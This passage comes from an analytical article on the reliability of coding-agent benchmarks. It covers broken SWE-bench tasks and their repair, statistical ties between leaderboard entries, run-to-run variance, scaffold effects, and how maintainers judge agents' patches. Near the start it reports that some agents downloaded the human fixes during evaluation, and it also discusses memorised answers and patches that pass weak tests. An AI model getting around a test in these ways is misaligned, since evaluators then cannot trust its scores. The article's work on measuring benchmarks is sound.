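One possible explanation is that agents looked up the fixes online. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, prevented this by cutting off all network access except to the model, after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the human fix in 71% of early trials. They also dropped eight tasks that need the internet for grading. Claude Opus 5.5 then solved at least 458 of the remaining 492 tasks (93%) and failed at most 34. Even if the eight dropped tasks were all among the flawed ones, the model must have passed at least 40 flawed tasks without going online.

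Internet access may matter a great deal for weaker models. Of the 45 tasks with the longest estimated times, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved about 40 in Vals AI's test but only 22 in Liu and Han's offline test. Both tests used the same release of the model and the same scaffold. Vals AI's description of its method doesn't mention blocking the internet. The two teams may also have set different limits on time and steps, so copying solutions from the internet may not explain the whole gap.

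The remaining possible explanations are that models remembered the answers, that they guessed well, or that OpenAI's reviewers were too pessimistic. Memory had become more likely by then, because Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, three months after OpenAI published an article criticizing the two tasks. The article names `get_annotation` and explains what the SymPy tests require, so a model trained on it could have learned the answers to both.

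A score of 96% doesn't prove that anyone cheated, and an agent that reaches it must be very good at ordinary issues. But the last dozen points are poor evidence of further progress. While many sound tasks remain unsolved, an agent can raise its score by getting better at fixing bugs. Once few of those tasks are left, it gains most of the remaining points by knowing or guessing what the hidden tests require. This looks like the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, but pressure to score well probably didn't cause it, since a developer who had never heard of SWE-bench Verified could get the same gains by training on recent public text.

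### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, turned out to have similar problems. OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, not counting any broken tasks that the filter missed.

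Honest agents may still be able to score above 70% on Pro, because OpenAI's definition of "broken" includes tasks whose tests check too little, which raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the investigating agents chose it in only 4.1%. The other common faults, such as overly strict tests and instructions that leave out or contradict what the tests require, lower scores. Because there are errors in both directions, the 80.3% that frontier models had reached could be too high or too low.

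### Repairing the benchmark

Scale AI published SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of Pro, in October 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

For 223 of the 480 repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, for instance so that the grader ran the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. The 480 repairs therefore don't mean that two-thirds of the benchmark was wrong in the sense OpenAI meant. Two audits by AI agents flagged 200 tasks as faulty, and engineers left 43 of those unchanged.

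Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. They required the instructions to state every behavior that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference fix achieves it. They didn't change tests to fit the instructions, and they discarded tasks whose tests were faulty. To check each rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new text alone. The rewrite went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than asking a reviewer whether the text looks clear, because someone who knows the answer easily overlooks what is missing.

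In one repaired task, from the security scanner Vuls, the agent must list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test requires the folder name without its ending, such as "Sample" for "Sample.app". The original instructions didn't mention removing the ending, and no agent had passed. After the engineers added that detail, all five systems in their comparison solved the task.

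Other failures came from the grader. Some correct fixes also update an example file that the hidden tests need to change. The old grader couldn't apply its own changes on top of the agent's, so it counted the attempt as a failure. Claude Opus 5 and the open model GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs this way on the original benchmark and none on V2.

These are some of the scores on V2, with those on a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks:

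| Model | V2, 642 tasks | Hard split, 51 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus 5 failed four of the 642 tasks, and every task was solved by at least one frontier model, so none is impossible. The Hard split contains the tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. It shows differences that the full set doesn't. For example, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 29 points apart on the split, and their order is reversed on V2 as a whole. But each task in the split is worth 2 points, and Dan and colleagues say that the split doesn't separate the top four systems. Choosing tasks by past failures also selects some that a model failed through bad luck.

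### How much of the rise came from the repairs

Anthropic had reported 79.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the original Pro, and the score on V2 is 20 points higher. Broken tasks may not account for the whole difference, because several other things changed too.

Discarding the 89 tasks accounts for part of the rise. A score of 79.2% on 731 tasks is about 579 passes. If the model had failed all 89, removing them would raise its score to 579 ÷ 642, or 90.2%, without any repairs. The actual effect is probably smaller, because Dan and colleagues discarded 33 of the 89 for insufficient tests, and the model may well have passed many of those.

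The test conditions also differed. Anthropic averaged five trials at the model's highest effort setting, while Dan and colleagues ran the model once, at the second-highest setting, with a limit of 50 minutes per task and no internet. Some of these differences would lower the V2 score, so the repairs could have raised it by more than a simple comparison suggests. A clean test would run one agent on both versions under the same conditions, but Dan and colleagues report only the V2 scores.

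The evidence is better for a small group of tasks. Of 27 tasks with rewritten instructions, no setup had solved 18 on the original benchmark, and every frontier system now solves the same 15 of those 18. It is hard to see what besides the new instructions could explain this change in so many tasks. Those 15 tasks are worth about 2 points on the original benchmark.

Even so, clearer instructions can make a task easier as well as fairer, and V2 leaves the agent even less to work out than the original Pro did. A score of 99.4% means the model can implement almost all of these specifications when they omit nothing important, though it may have seen some of the fixes in training.

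### How to tell whether two agents are tied

Broken tasks affect everyone's score. A leaderboard also ranks agents against each other, and for that it matters how many tasks they disagree on.

Two agents that attempt the same tasks will both solve many and both fail some, and these tasks can't show which agent is better. McNemar's test, a standard statistical method for paired results, therefore uses only the tasks that exactly one agent solved. If the agents are equally good, each such task is as likely to favor one agent as the other.

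Suppose that agents A and B disagree on ten tasks, and A wins nine of them. Ten coin tosses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Ten of these have exactly nine heads and one has ten heads. Since B could have been the lucky one instead, we double the total:

2 × (10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 2%

A split this uneven would be rare between equal agents, so A is probably better. Researchers usually require a figure below 5%. Less lopsided splits don't come close:

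| Solved only by A | Solved only by B | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equal agents |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2% |
| 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 7 | 3 | 34% |
| 6 | 4 | 75% |

The same lead can therefore be good evidence in one comparison and poor evidence in another. Dan and colleagues ran the open model Kimi K3 on V2 in three scaffolds. It led by 1.7 points with OpenCode over Pi, solving 17 tasks only with OpenCode and 6 only with Pi. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. Its lead with mini-SWE-agent over Pi was almost as large, at 1.6 points, but the split was 20 to 10, which would occur about 10% of the time. They made nine such comparisons, so even the 3% result isn't very surprising.

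### Ties at the top of Verified

Liu and colleagues applied this test to the 30 highest-scoring entries on the Verified leaderboard. They compared each entry with the one directly below it and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other didn't solve.

In a typical pair, the entries disagreed on 61 tasks and their totals differed by one. If the agents are equal, the lead has a standard deviation of √61, or about 7.8 tasks, and chance alone produces a lead of more than about 15 tasks (1.96 standard deviations) only 5% of the time. The exact version of the test requires a lead of 17 tasks, or 3.4 points, for significance at the 5% level.

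Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between leaderboard entries up to five ranks apart. Among all 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, they found that 194 differ significantly, but only 41 do after a correction for the number of comparisons. They suggest replacing the thirty ranks with three groups, the top one running from 76.4% to 79.2%, or with only two groups under the stricter correction. Agents in the same group may still differ in ability, since the test may have too little evidence to tell them apart.

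The method does detect differences that are large enough. On the full SWE-bench set of 2,294 tasks, where the 24 entries range from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separates 14 of 23 neighboring pairs. Other AI leaderboards also separate entries better than Verified does. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) used a somewhat different standard and found that 11 of 40 pairs on one leaderboard for general language models and 4 of 9 on another were too close to call.

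SWE-bench Verified does a poor job of separating the leading agents because they solve mostly the same tasks. All of the top ten solved 285 tasks and none of them solved another 51, so only 164 tasks distinguish them. Discarding the uninformative tasks wouldn't help. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores on just the 209 tasks that distinguish the top twenty, the gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. But there were still no significant differences between neighbors, because McNemar's test already ignores tasks on which both agents get the same result. If more tasks of the same kind were added, it would take about 26,000 of them to separate a typical pair near the top.

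### The same agent on another day

These tests treat each agent's result as fixed, but an agent's result varies from run to run. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings on Verified ten times each. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models to always choose the most likely next word didn't remove the variation. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and a small early difference could lead to a completely different approach.

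The agents in that experiment scored between about 16% and 64%. The strongest models probably vary less, because they fail few tasks. In Liu and Han's larger task set, repeat runs of models that scored between 70% and 84% differed by 1 to 2 points, which is still enough to reverse a one-point lead.

Averaging several runs helps, but slowly. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, cite the estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement on Verified and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. A standard formula gives the same numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, one needs

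runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ gap²

where s is the standard deviation between runs. If s is 1.5 points, a gap of 2 points requires 8.8 runs and a gap of 1 point requires 35.3. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs, because it appears squared in the formula.

### What the scaffold adds

Leaderboard entries that use the same model in different scaffolds can differ much more in score than repeat runs do. Liu and colleagues found nine scaffolds on the Verified leaderboard that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lowest-scoring one solved 168 tasks and the highest solved 317, a gap of 29.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 across the whole top thirty.

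That comparison can't show how much the scaffolds themselves contributed, because different teams submitted the entries at different times and put different amounts of work into them. One company submitted its scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so a scaffold can change a lot while keeping the same name.

Liu and Han ran the controlled version of this experiment in 2026. They tested seven newer models on the same tasks, without internet access, in the same three scaffolds: Anthropic's own Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent. They repeated many of the runs to measure how much scores varied by chance. On their larger task set, they could establish that the difference was no more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored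 95.1%, 93.1% and 93.4% in the three scaffolds. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed about 13% of the results, about the same share as rerunning the same scaffold.

There were exceptions in both directions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, apparently because it didn't continue when the model's answer reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern on V2, where the choice of scaffold changed the scores of two open models by less than 2 points and that of a third, Inkling, by 7.5.

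So the 29.8-point range is a poor guide to current agents. The best models now do well in almost any competent scaffold, but a poor match between model and scaffold can still lower the score by several points. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 ranks 19th with mini-SWE-agent (82.6%) and 37th with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool (76.4%).

### What a buyer can learn from a one-point lead

One point on Verified is five tasks. A one-point lead is most convincing if the leader solved everything its rival solved and five tasks more. The agents then disagree on only those five, and if they were equally good, the same agent would solve all five 2 × (1/2)⁵ of the time, or about 6%. This is just above the 5% threshold, so a one-point lead on this benchmark, based on one run of each agent, can never be statistically significant.

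The buyer still learns that neither agent is far ahead on tasks of this kind. If the two get different results on 61 tasks, as is typical near the top of the older leaderboard, a measured lead of 1 point is compatible with anything from a true deficit of about 2 points to a true lead of about 4. For many purchases, that is enough for the buyer to move on to other questions, such as price. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 solved three more tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro but cost $1.29 per task, compared with $0.10.

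Dozens of repeat runs in the same scaffold could establish that a one-point lead is real. But when scores are above 90%, the five extra tasks behind that lead could easily be ones with faulty tests, and a buyer has no reason to care about solving those. The buyer also has different code and perhaps a different scaffold.

A trial on the buyer's own tasks avoids most of these problems if it is large enough. Liu and Han estimate that a trial of 45 tasks would reveal a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one of 445 tasks would reveal a 5-point difference about four times in five. A company that tries two agents on 20 of its own bugs will notice if one is hopeless, but it is unlikely to learn which of two good ones is better.

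## Passing the tests compared with being accepted by maintainers

SWE-bench doesn't grade whether other people will understand the code, whether it follows the project's conventions, or whether the patch changes more than it needs to. Maintainers care about these things even when a patch works, because they have to maintain the code afterwards.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) was an early attempt to see how much this matters. Staff at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but was unusable as it stood because of weak tests, formatting errors or poor quality. In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which maintainers reviewed the code.

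### A blind review of 296 changes

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models in Epoch AI's benchmark runs, and 47 of the human-written changes that the projects had originally merged. Of the AI-written changes, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR used the other 31 only as a side check, and in its main analysis counted every change that failed the tests as a rejection.

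The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issues were open. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change, though they could sometimes have guessed. It made allowances for the agents by deleting their leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, but they knew the changes had passed a set of tests.

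They accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which the projects had merged at the time. Most of the rejected ones can't have been far off, because the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to mergeable on average. METR treated the 68% as the most one could expect from good code under this kind of review, and divided by it:

normalized acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate ÷ 0.68

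A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore has a corrected rate of 50%. On this scale, the models' resolution rates were on average 24.2 points higher than their acceptance rates (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the correction. Even with the correction, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 47 reviews. The 95% confidence interval for the human acceptance rate runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 18 points at the low end of that interval and 30 at the high end. The maintainers may also have recognized some human changes from their own projects and judged them more leniently, which would make the gap look too large. Neither problem seems likely to eliminate the gap.

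### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or it was badly written by the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | What METR found in the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Fewest passes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted, but also more that passed without properly fixing the issue |
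| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more accepted; many former test failures now failed only on code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker on code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly an improvement in code quality |

A change that passes the tests without fixing the issue is like the wrong fixes that Yu and colleagues caught with stricter tests, and better tests could catch it too. Rejections for code quality are different because the code may behave correctly, as the tests showed, but not meet the maintainer's other requirements.

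METR interprets the rejections cautiously because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. It thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the quality problems. The study also covers only one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

### A gap can widen without any decay

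The lines for resolution and acceptance in METR's main chart move apart over time, which looks like a Goodhart effect. But they would also move apart if the tests were exactly as informative as they had always been. Suppose that maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass:

| Resolution rate | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 60% | 30% | 30 points |
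| 80% | 40% | 40 points |

The gap between passing and accepted changes doubles, but each extra point on the benchmark still comes with half a point of acceptable work, as it did at the start. A Goodhart effect would require a fall in the share of passing changes that maintainers accept.

According to METR, the gap widened by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). That is significant only at the 10% level, and METR calls it weak evidence. It is also slightly less than a constant share would produce. In this sample the resolution rate rose from about 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a straight line through all five models climbs by about 28 points a year. The average gap was 24.2 points and the average resolution rate about 56%, so the gap was about 43% of the resolution rate. Had it stayed at 43% throughout, it would have widened by

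28 × 0.43 ≈ 12 points a year

The share of passing changes that maintainers accept doesn't seem to have fallen. On the fitted lines, it rises slightly, from about 50% in mid-2024 to 58% in September 2025, after the correction for human changes.

This is far from proof that the accepted share was constant. METR's appendix plots the share for each model, but with only 30 to 63 passing changes per model, each figure is uncertain by about 12 to 17 percentage points in either direction. The confidence interval for the yearly widening reaches about 20 points, and a trend that steep would mean the accepted share had dropped from about three quarters to about half. The study shows no sign of a Goodhart effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

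The trend also depends on which models and projects are included. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the estimated widening fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest, each of which had a single reviewer, and narrowed by 12 points a year in scikit-learn.

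### Did mergeable code stop improving in 2025?

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* is much more pessimistic about the same data. It looks only at the acceptance rates and compares three descriptions of them: a gentle rise, a single jump around the end of 2024, and no change. Leaving out one model at a time, it fits each description to the other four and checks how well it predicts the missing one. It scores the predictions with the Brier score, an average squared error whose square root gives the typical size of a prediction error.

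| Description | Brier score | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle rise | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| One jump, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant throughout | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The post concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a year, because the two descriptions with no growth during 2025 did better.

If that were right, it would be good evidence that the score had stopped tracking engineering ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 51 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63. If maintainers would accept no more of the second model's changes than of the first's, the share of passing changes they would accept must have fallen by about a fifth.

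But five data points can't support the conclusion. The three descriptions differ by less than 1.5 percentage points in their typical prediction error, while chance alone gives each acceptance rate an error of about 6 points. The method also puts the rising line at a disadvantage, because when it leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model from 2024, it estimates that model's rate from four others released within about seven months of each other. And the best-scoring description allows for no progress even between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, where METR saw a large increase.

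Readers of the post objected to including GPT-5. It is the only OpenAI model in the study, comes near the end, and did badly on code quality, so it lowers the end of the trend line for reasons that may have little to do with time. METR's estimates of the task length each model can manage are consistent with this objection. Based on the maintainers' decisions, the four Claude models, in order of release, succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 2, 6, 4 and 8 minutes, and GPT-5 does so on tasks of about 2 minutes. (Based on the tests, the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 50 minutes.) These estimates are also noisy, but they don't look flat.

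As other readers pointed out, a yes-or-no verdict on a first attempt can hide progress, because an agent that used to make four mistakes per change and now makes one is still rejected. METR's alternative measure should have detected some of this progress, since it counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to mergeable. The results were much the same.

The data can't settle the argument. If maintainers accepted a constant share of the patches that pass the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 should beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about 7 points on the normalized scale, but the chance error in a difference between two such models is up to about 9 points. The post adds that newer models may well have taken another step up, and that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

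### One wrongful rejection in 27 issues

For its main figures, METR assumes that maintainers would reject every change that fails the tests. It checked this assumption using the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 issues. In only one of those issues (3.7%) had a valid change failed the tests. In OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, 59.4% of the examined tasks had serious flaws.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. OpenAI audited only the tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably, which are likely to include most of the bad tests. The flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. METR didn't choose its 31 changes at random but took them from a pilot and a later check. With one case in 27, the true rate in such a sample could be as high as 19%, so the two results don't clearly conflict.

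The two teams also counted different things. OpenAI's reviewers looked for tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR's maintainers judged the particular changes they were given. An agent that misunderstands the bug deserves to fail even if the test is also unfair. Stronger agents should therefore have more correct solutions rejected by unfair tests, and there is some evidence that they do. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, a study of failed attempts found 39 faulty tasks that an inspection of the tasks themselves had missed. Some faults became apparent only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it. METR's low figure is probably about right for the agents it studied and too low for those of late 2026.

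### Writing down what a maintainer would refuse

For 2026 models, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks in which experts write requirements in advance and a program or a language model checks each change against them. This is cheaper than having maintainers read every change, and it gives every agent the same reviewer.

The most elaborate example is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning their standards into a list of criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet to be merged, and an agent that violates any of them scores zero on the task. The others, such as readability, add to the score. Ordinary tests check the code's behavior, while other checks limit which files an agent may touch and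 how many lines it may change. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes there would not have caught the bug.

One task shows the kind of fault that ordinary tests miss. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the maintainer had made this fault a blocker. If a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there, and the rest will still go to the error output.

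Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model in June 2026, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Scores then rose quickly. *Working at the frontier*, a customer story on Anthropic's website, reports that the company's previous Opus model scored around 10% on the hardest tasks and Claude Fable 5 about 30%. The story is advertising, but the numbers come from Cognition, whose staff at first suspected a bug. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Some of these criteria test thoroughness, such as whether a model fixes a bug everywhere it occurs even when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the new version and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, 1.1.

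These percentages are weighted scores on deliberately hard tasks, so they don't measure what share of ordinary changes a maintainer would merge. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that agents had only been getting better at passing tests. FrontierCode may also become a target now that AI companies quote it. Cognition keeps the tasks private, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives a zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution.

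Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI and two American universities, comes closer to measuring what share of test-passing code maintainers would accept. It reports how many tasks an agent solves according to the tests, and how many it solves "tastefully", meaning the code also passes checks for bloat, local conventions and general quality. An AI model calibrated against human reviewers judges whether a solution is tasteful. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of passing solutions that are also tasteful. The figures below come from Snorkel AI's leaderboard, and the shares are calculated from them.

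| Model | Passes the tests | Also passes the quality checks | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5% | 2.1% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1% | 6.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% | 33% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35.8% | 17.9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |

Among the Gemini models, the share rises with the scores, the opposite of what a Goodhart effect would produce. The exact numbers are weak evidence, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's 22% is about two tasks out of nine. The differences between developers are larger than any trend, as they were for GPT-5 in METR's study, and are useful to a buyer comparing two models with similar test scores. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had tied for first place with 33 tasteful solutions each, or 34.7%, but had only 13 of those tasks in common.

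*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) likewise builds in faults that a maintainer would refuse to merge, but awards partial credit. The typical request is 148 words, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on this benchmark, compared with at least 93% on Verified. Pigott chose the tasks because current models found them hard, so the difference reflects the selection as much as code quality.

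### Do agents change too much?

A common complaint about agents is that they rewrite more than the task requires. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined this in 6,728 passing changes by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. Most of the extra edits were new tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which a maintainer might welcome.

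To find superfluous code, the researchers undid one block of edits at a time and reran the hidden tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's code and nearly 14% of those in the human fixes were unneeded, so the agents were slightly tidier by this measure. The order reversed under a stricter check that also compared how the program behaved on new inputs, with the agents 4.5 points worse than the developers. Of the agents' blocks that were counted as unneeded and then probed, 89% did change the program's behavior, for example by hiding an error, so a reviewer would have reason to ask about them.

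If training for high scores made code sloppier, we might expect the top-scoring models to leave the most unneeded code. Goel and colleagues found practically no such relationship on Verified (a correlation of −0.10 between resolution rate and the share of needed code), but a clear one on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks (−0.59). They don't establish why, and a comparison between models can't separate the effect of training from other differences between strong and weak models. Still, of the results here, the DeepSWE correlation counts most against the view that quality simply rises with scores.

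### Is acceptance the right target?

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that coding benchmarks have a more basic problem than weak tests. They work at Tessl, a software company that has built its own system for managing coding agents. They point out that people use a model together with a scaffold, project instructions, automated checks and reviewers, and that a benchmark reduces all of this to one number. On Terminal-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the scaffold. A single number also doesn't show developers which part of their system to fix.

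Their other objection is that good alternatives to the reference fix can fail the hidden tests, while an agent can pass them all and still leave the codebase worse. They would rather grade properties that any good solution should have, such as reusing existing code instead of duplicating it, but they admit that nobody yet knows how to specify such properties reliably. METR's rejections and OpenAI's audit support this objection well. Their objection about scaffolds is weaker on Verified, where Liu and Han found that the choice of scaffold makes little difference to most current models.

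Gorinova and colleagues also cite research on 456,000 pull requests by agents, in which projects accepted between 35% and 64%, and contrast this with scores above 70% on Verified. The comparison is weak evidence because the tasks are different, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of human changes that their own projects had merged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from a manual inspection of 717 pull requests that the outcome alone is not enough to judge an agent's performance, because reviewers' comments and people's own edits also affect the outcome.

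Acceptance can also be too lenient a standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged agent-written fixes for slow code. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show whether the fix worked. FrontierCode's check on the agent's own tests would have failed those tests.

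Maintainers can also miss problems in ordinary changes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents, and little at the time of merging indicated which changes would need one. The same agent supplied the fix in about 70% of cases.

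## Whether training for issue resolution improves other coding work

Koretz and colleagues uncovered inflated maths scores by giving pupils a test that nobody had prepared them for. Researchers can likewise use a second test to check two separate things about a coding model: whether training it to resolve issues also makes it better at other coding, and whether it does as well on issues it can't have seen before.

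### Seven models trained to resolve issues

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Several teams have fine-tuned small open models on transcripts of agents resolving GitHub issues, and their SWE-bench scores rose a lot. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, compared seven of these models with the ones they started from. They chose Django, which supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and built three other kinds of task from its code:

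- write a missing method (a function attached to a class) from a description;
- finish a method when given the first half;
- find and repair a broken method, using the error output from Django's tests.

Each kind has 359 test cases, and Django's own tests determine whether an answer is right. A model that had really become better at working with Django's code should improve on at least some of them. The team also used 341 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles.

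The table shows how many points the fine-tuned models gained or lost, for four of the seven and for the median.

| Fine-tuned model | SWE-bench | Write | Finish | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
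| Median of all seven | +27.4 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −6.7 | −0.9 |

All seven models gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench, but they got worse in 18 of the 28 other comparisons. That count alone is weak evidence of harm, since 28 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly nearly one time in five. The pattern by task is more informative, because six of the seven models got slightly better at writing methods and six got worse at repairing them. The largest gain in writing methods was 4.7 points, or 17 methods, in a single run. So there is little sign that the gains on SWE-bench carried over, even to other work on the same code.

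### Better at using tools, not at writing code

Some of the losses come from formatting. The fine-tuned models had learned to answer in the format that an agent's scaffold expects, and some kept doing so when the task called for plain code. SWE-agent-LM-7B wrapped many of its answers in tags that the grading program couldn't parse, which is largely why its score for writing methods fell from 52.9% to 5.9%. Across the three Django tasks, formatting and parsing problems account for 47% of the cases where a fine-tuned model failed and the original model had succeeded, and real mistakes in the code account for the other 53%.

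In the main tests, the models also had no scaffold, although they had been trained to work inside one. To check how much this mattered, Shibaev and colleagues had two of the fine-tuned models and their original versions write methods as agents, with at most ten steps per task.

| Model | Without a scaffold | In a scaffold, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (original) | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B (fine-tuned) | 5.9% | 24.5% |
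| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (original) | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B (fine-tuned) | 66.6% | 39.6% |

In the scaffold, both fine-tuned models beat their originals easily, on a kind of task that their training hadn't covered. That is a real transfer of skill, and Shibaev and colleagues give it too little weight when they conclude that there was almost none. But what transferred seems to be the ability to operate the tools. When they allowed the larger fine-tuned model 75 steps instead of ten, it reached 63.5%, about what the original model scores with no scaffold at all. (They didn't give the original 75 steps.)

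This also suggests that the original 32B model may have scored only 7% on SWE-bench mostly because it couldn't handle the scaffold. If so, much of the 33-point gain came from learning to search files and submit a change, and little came from better debugging. The improvement is still useful to anyone who wants an agent, but it can't be repeated, since a model only has to learn to use its tools once.

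### Training on one Django task at a time

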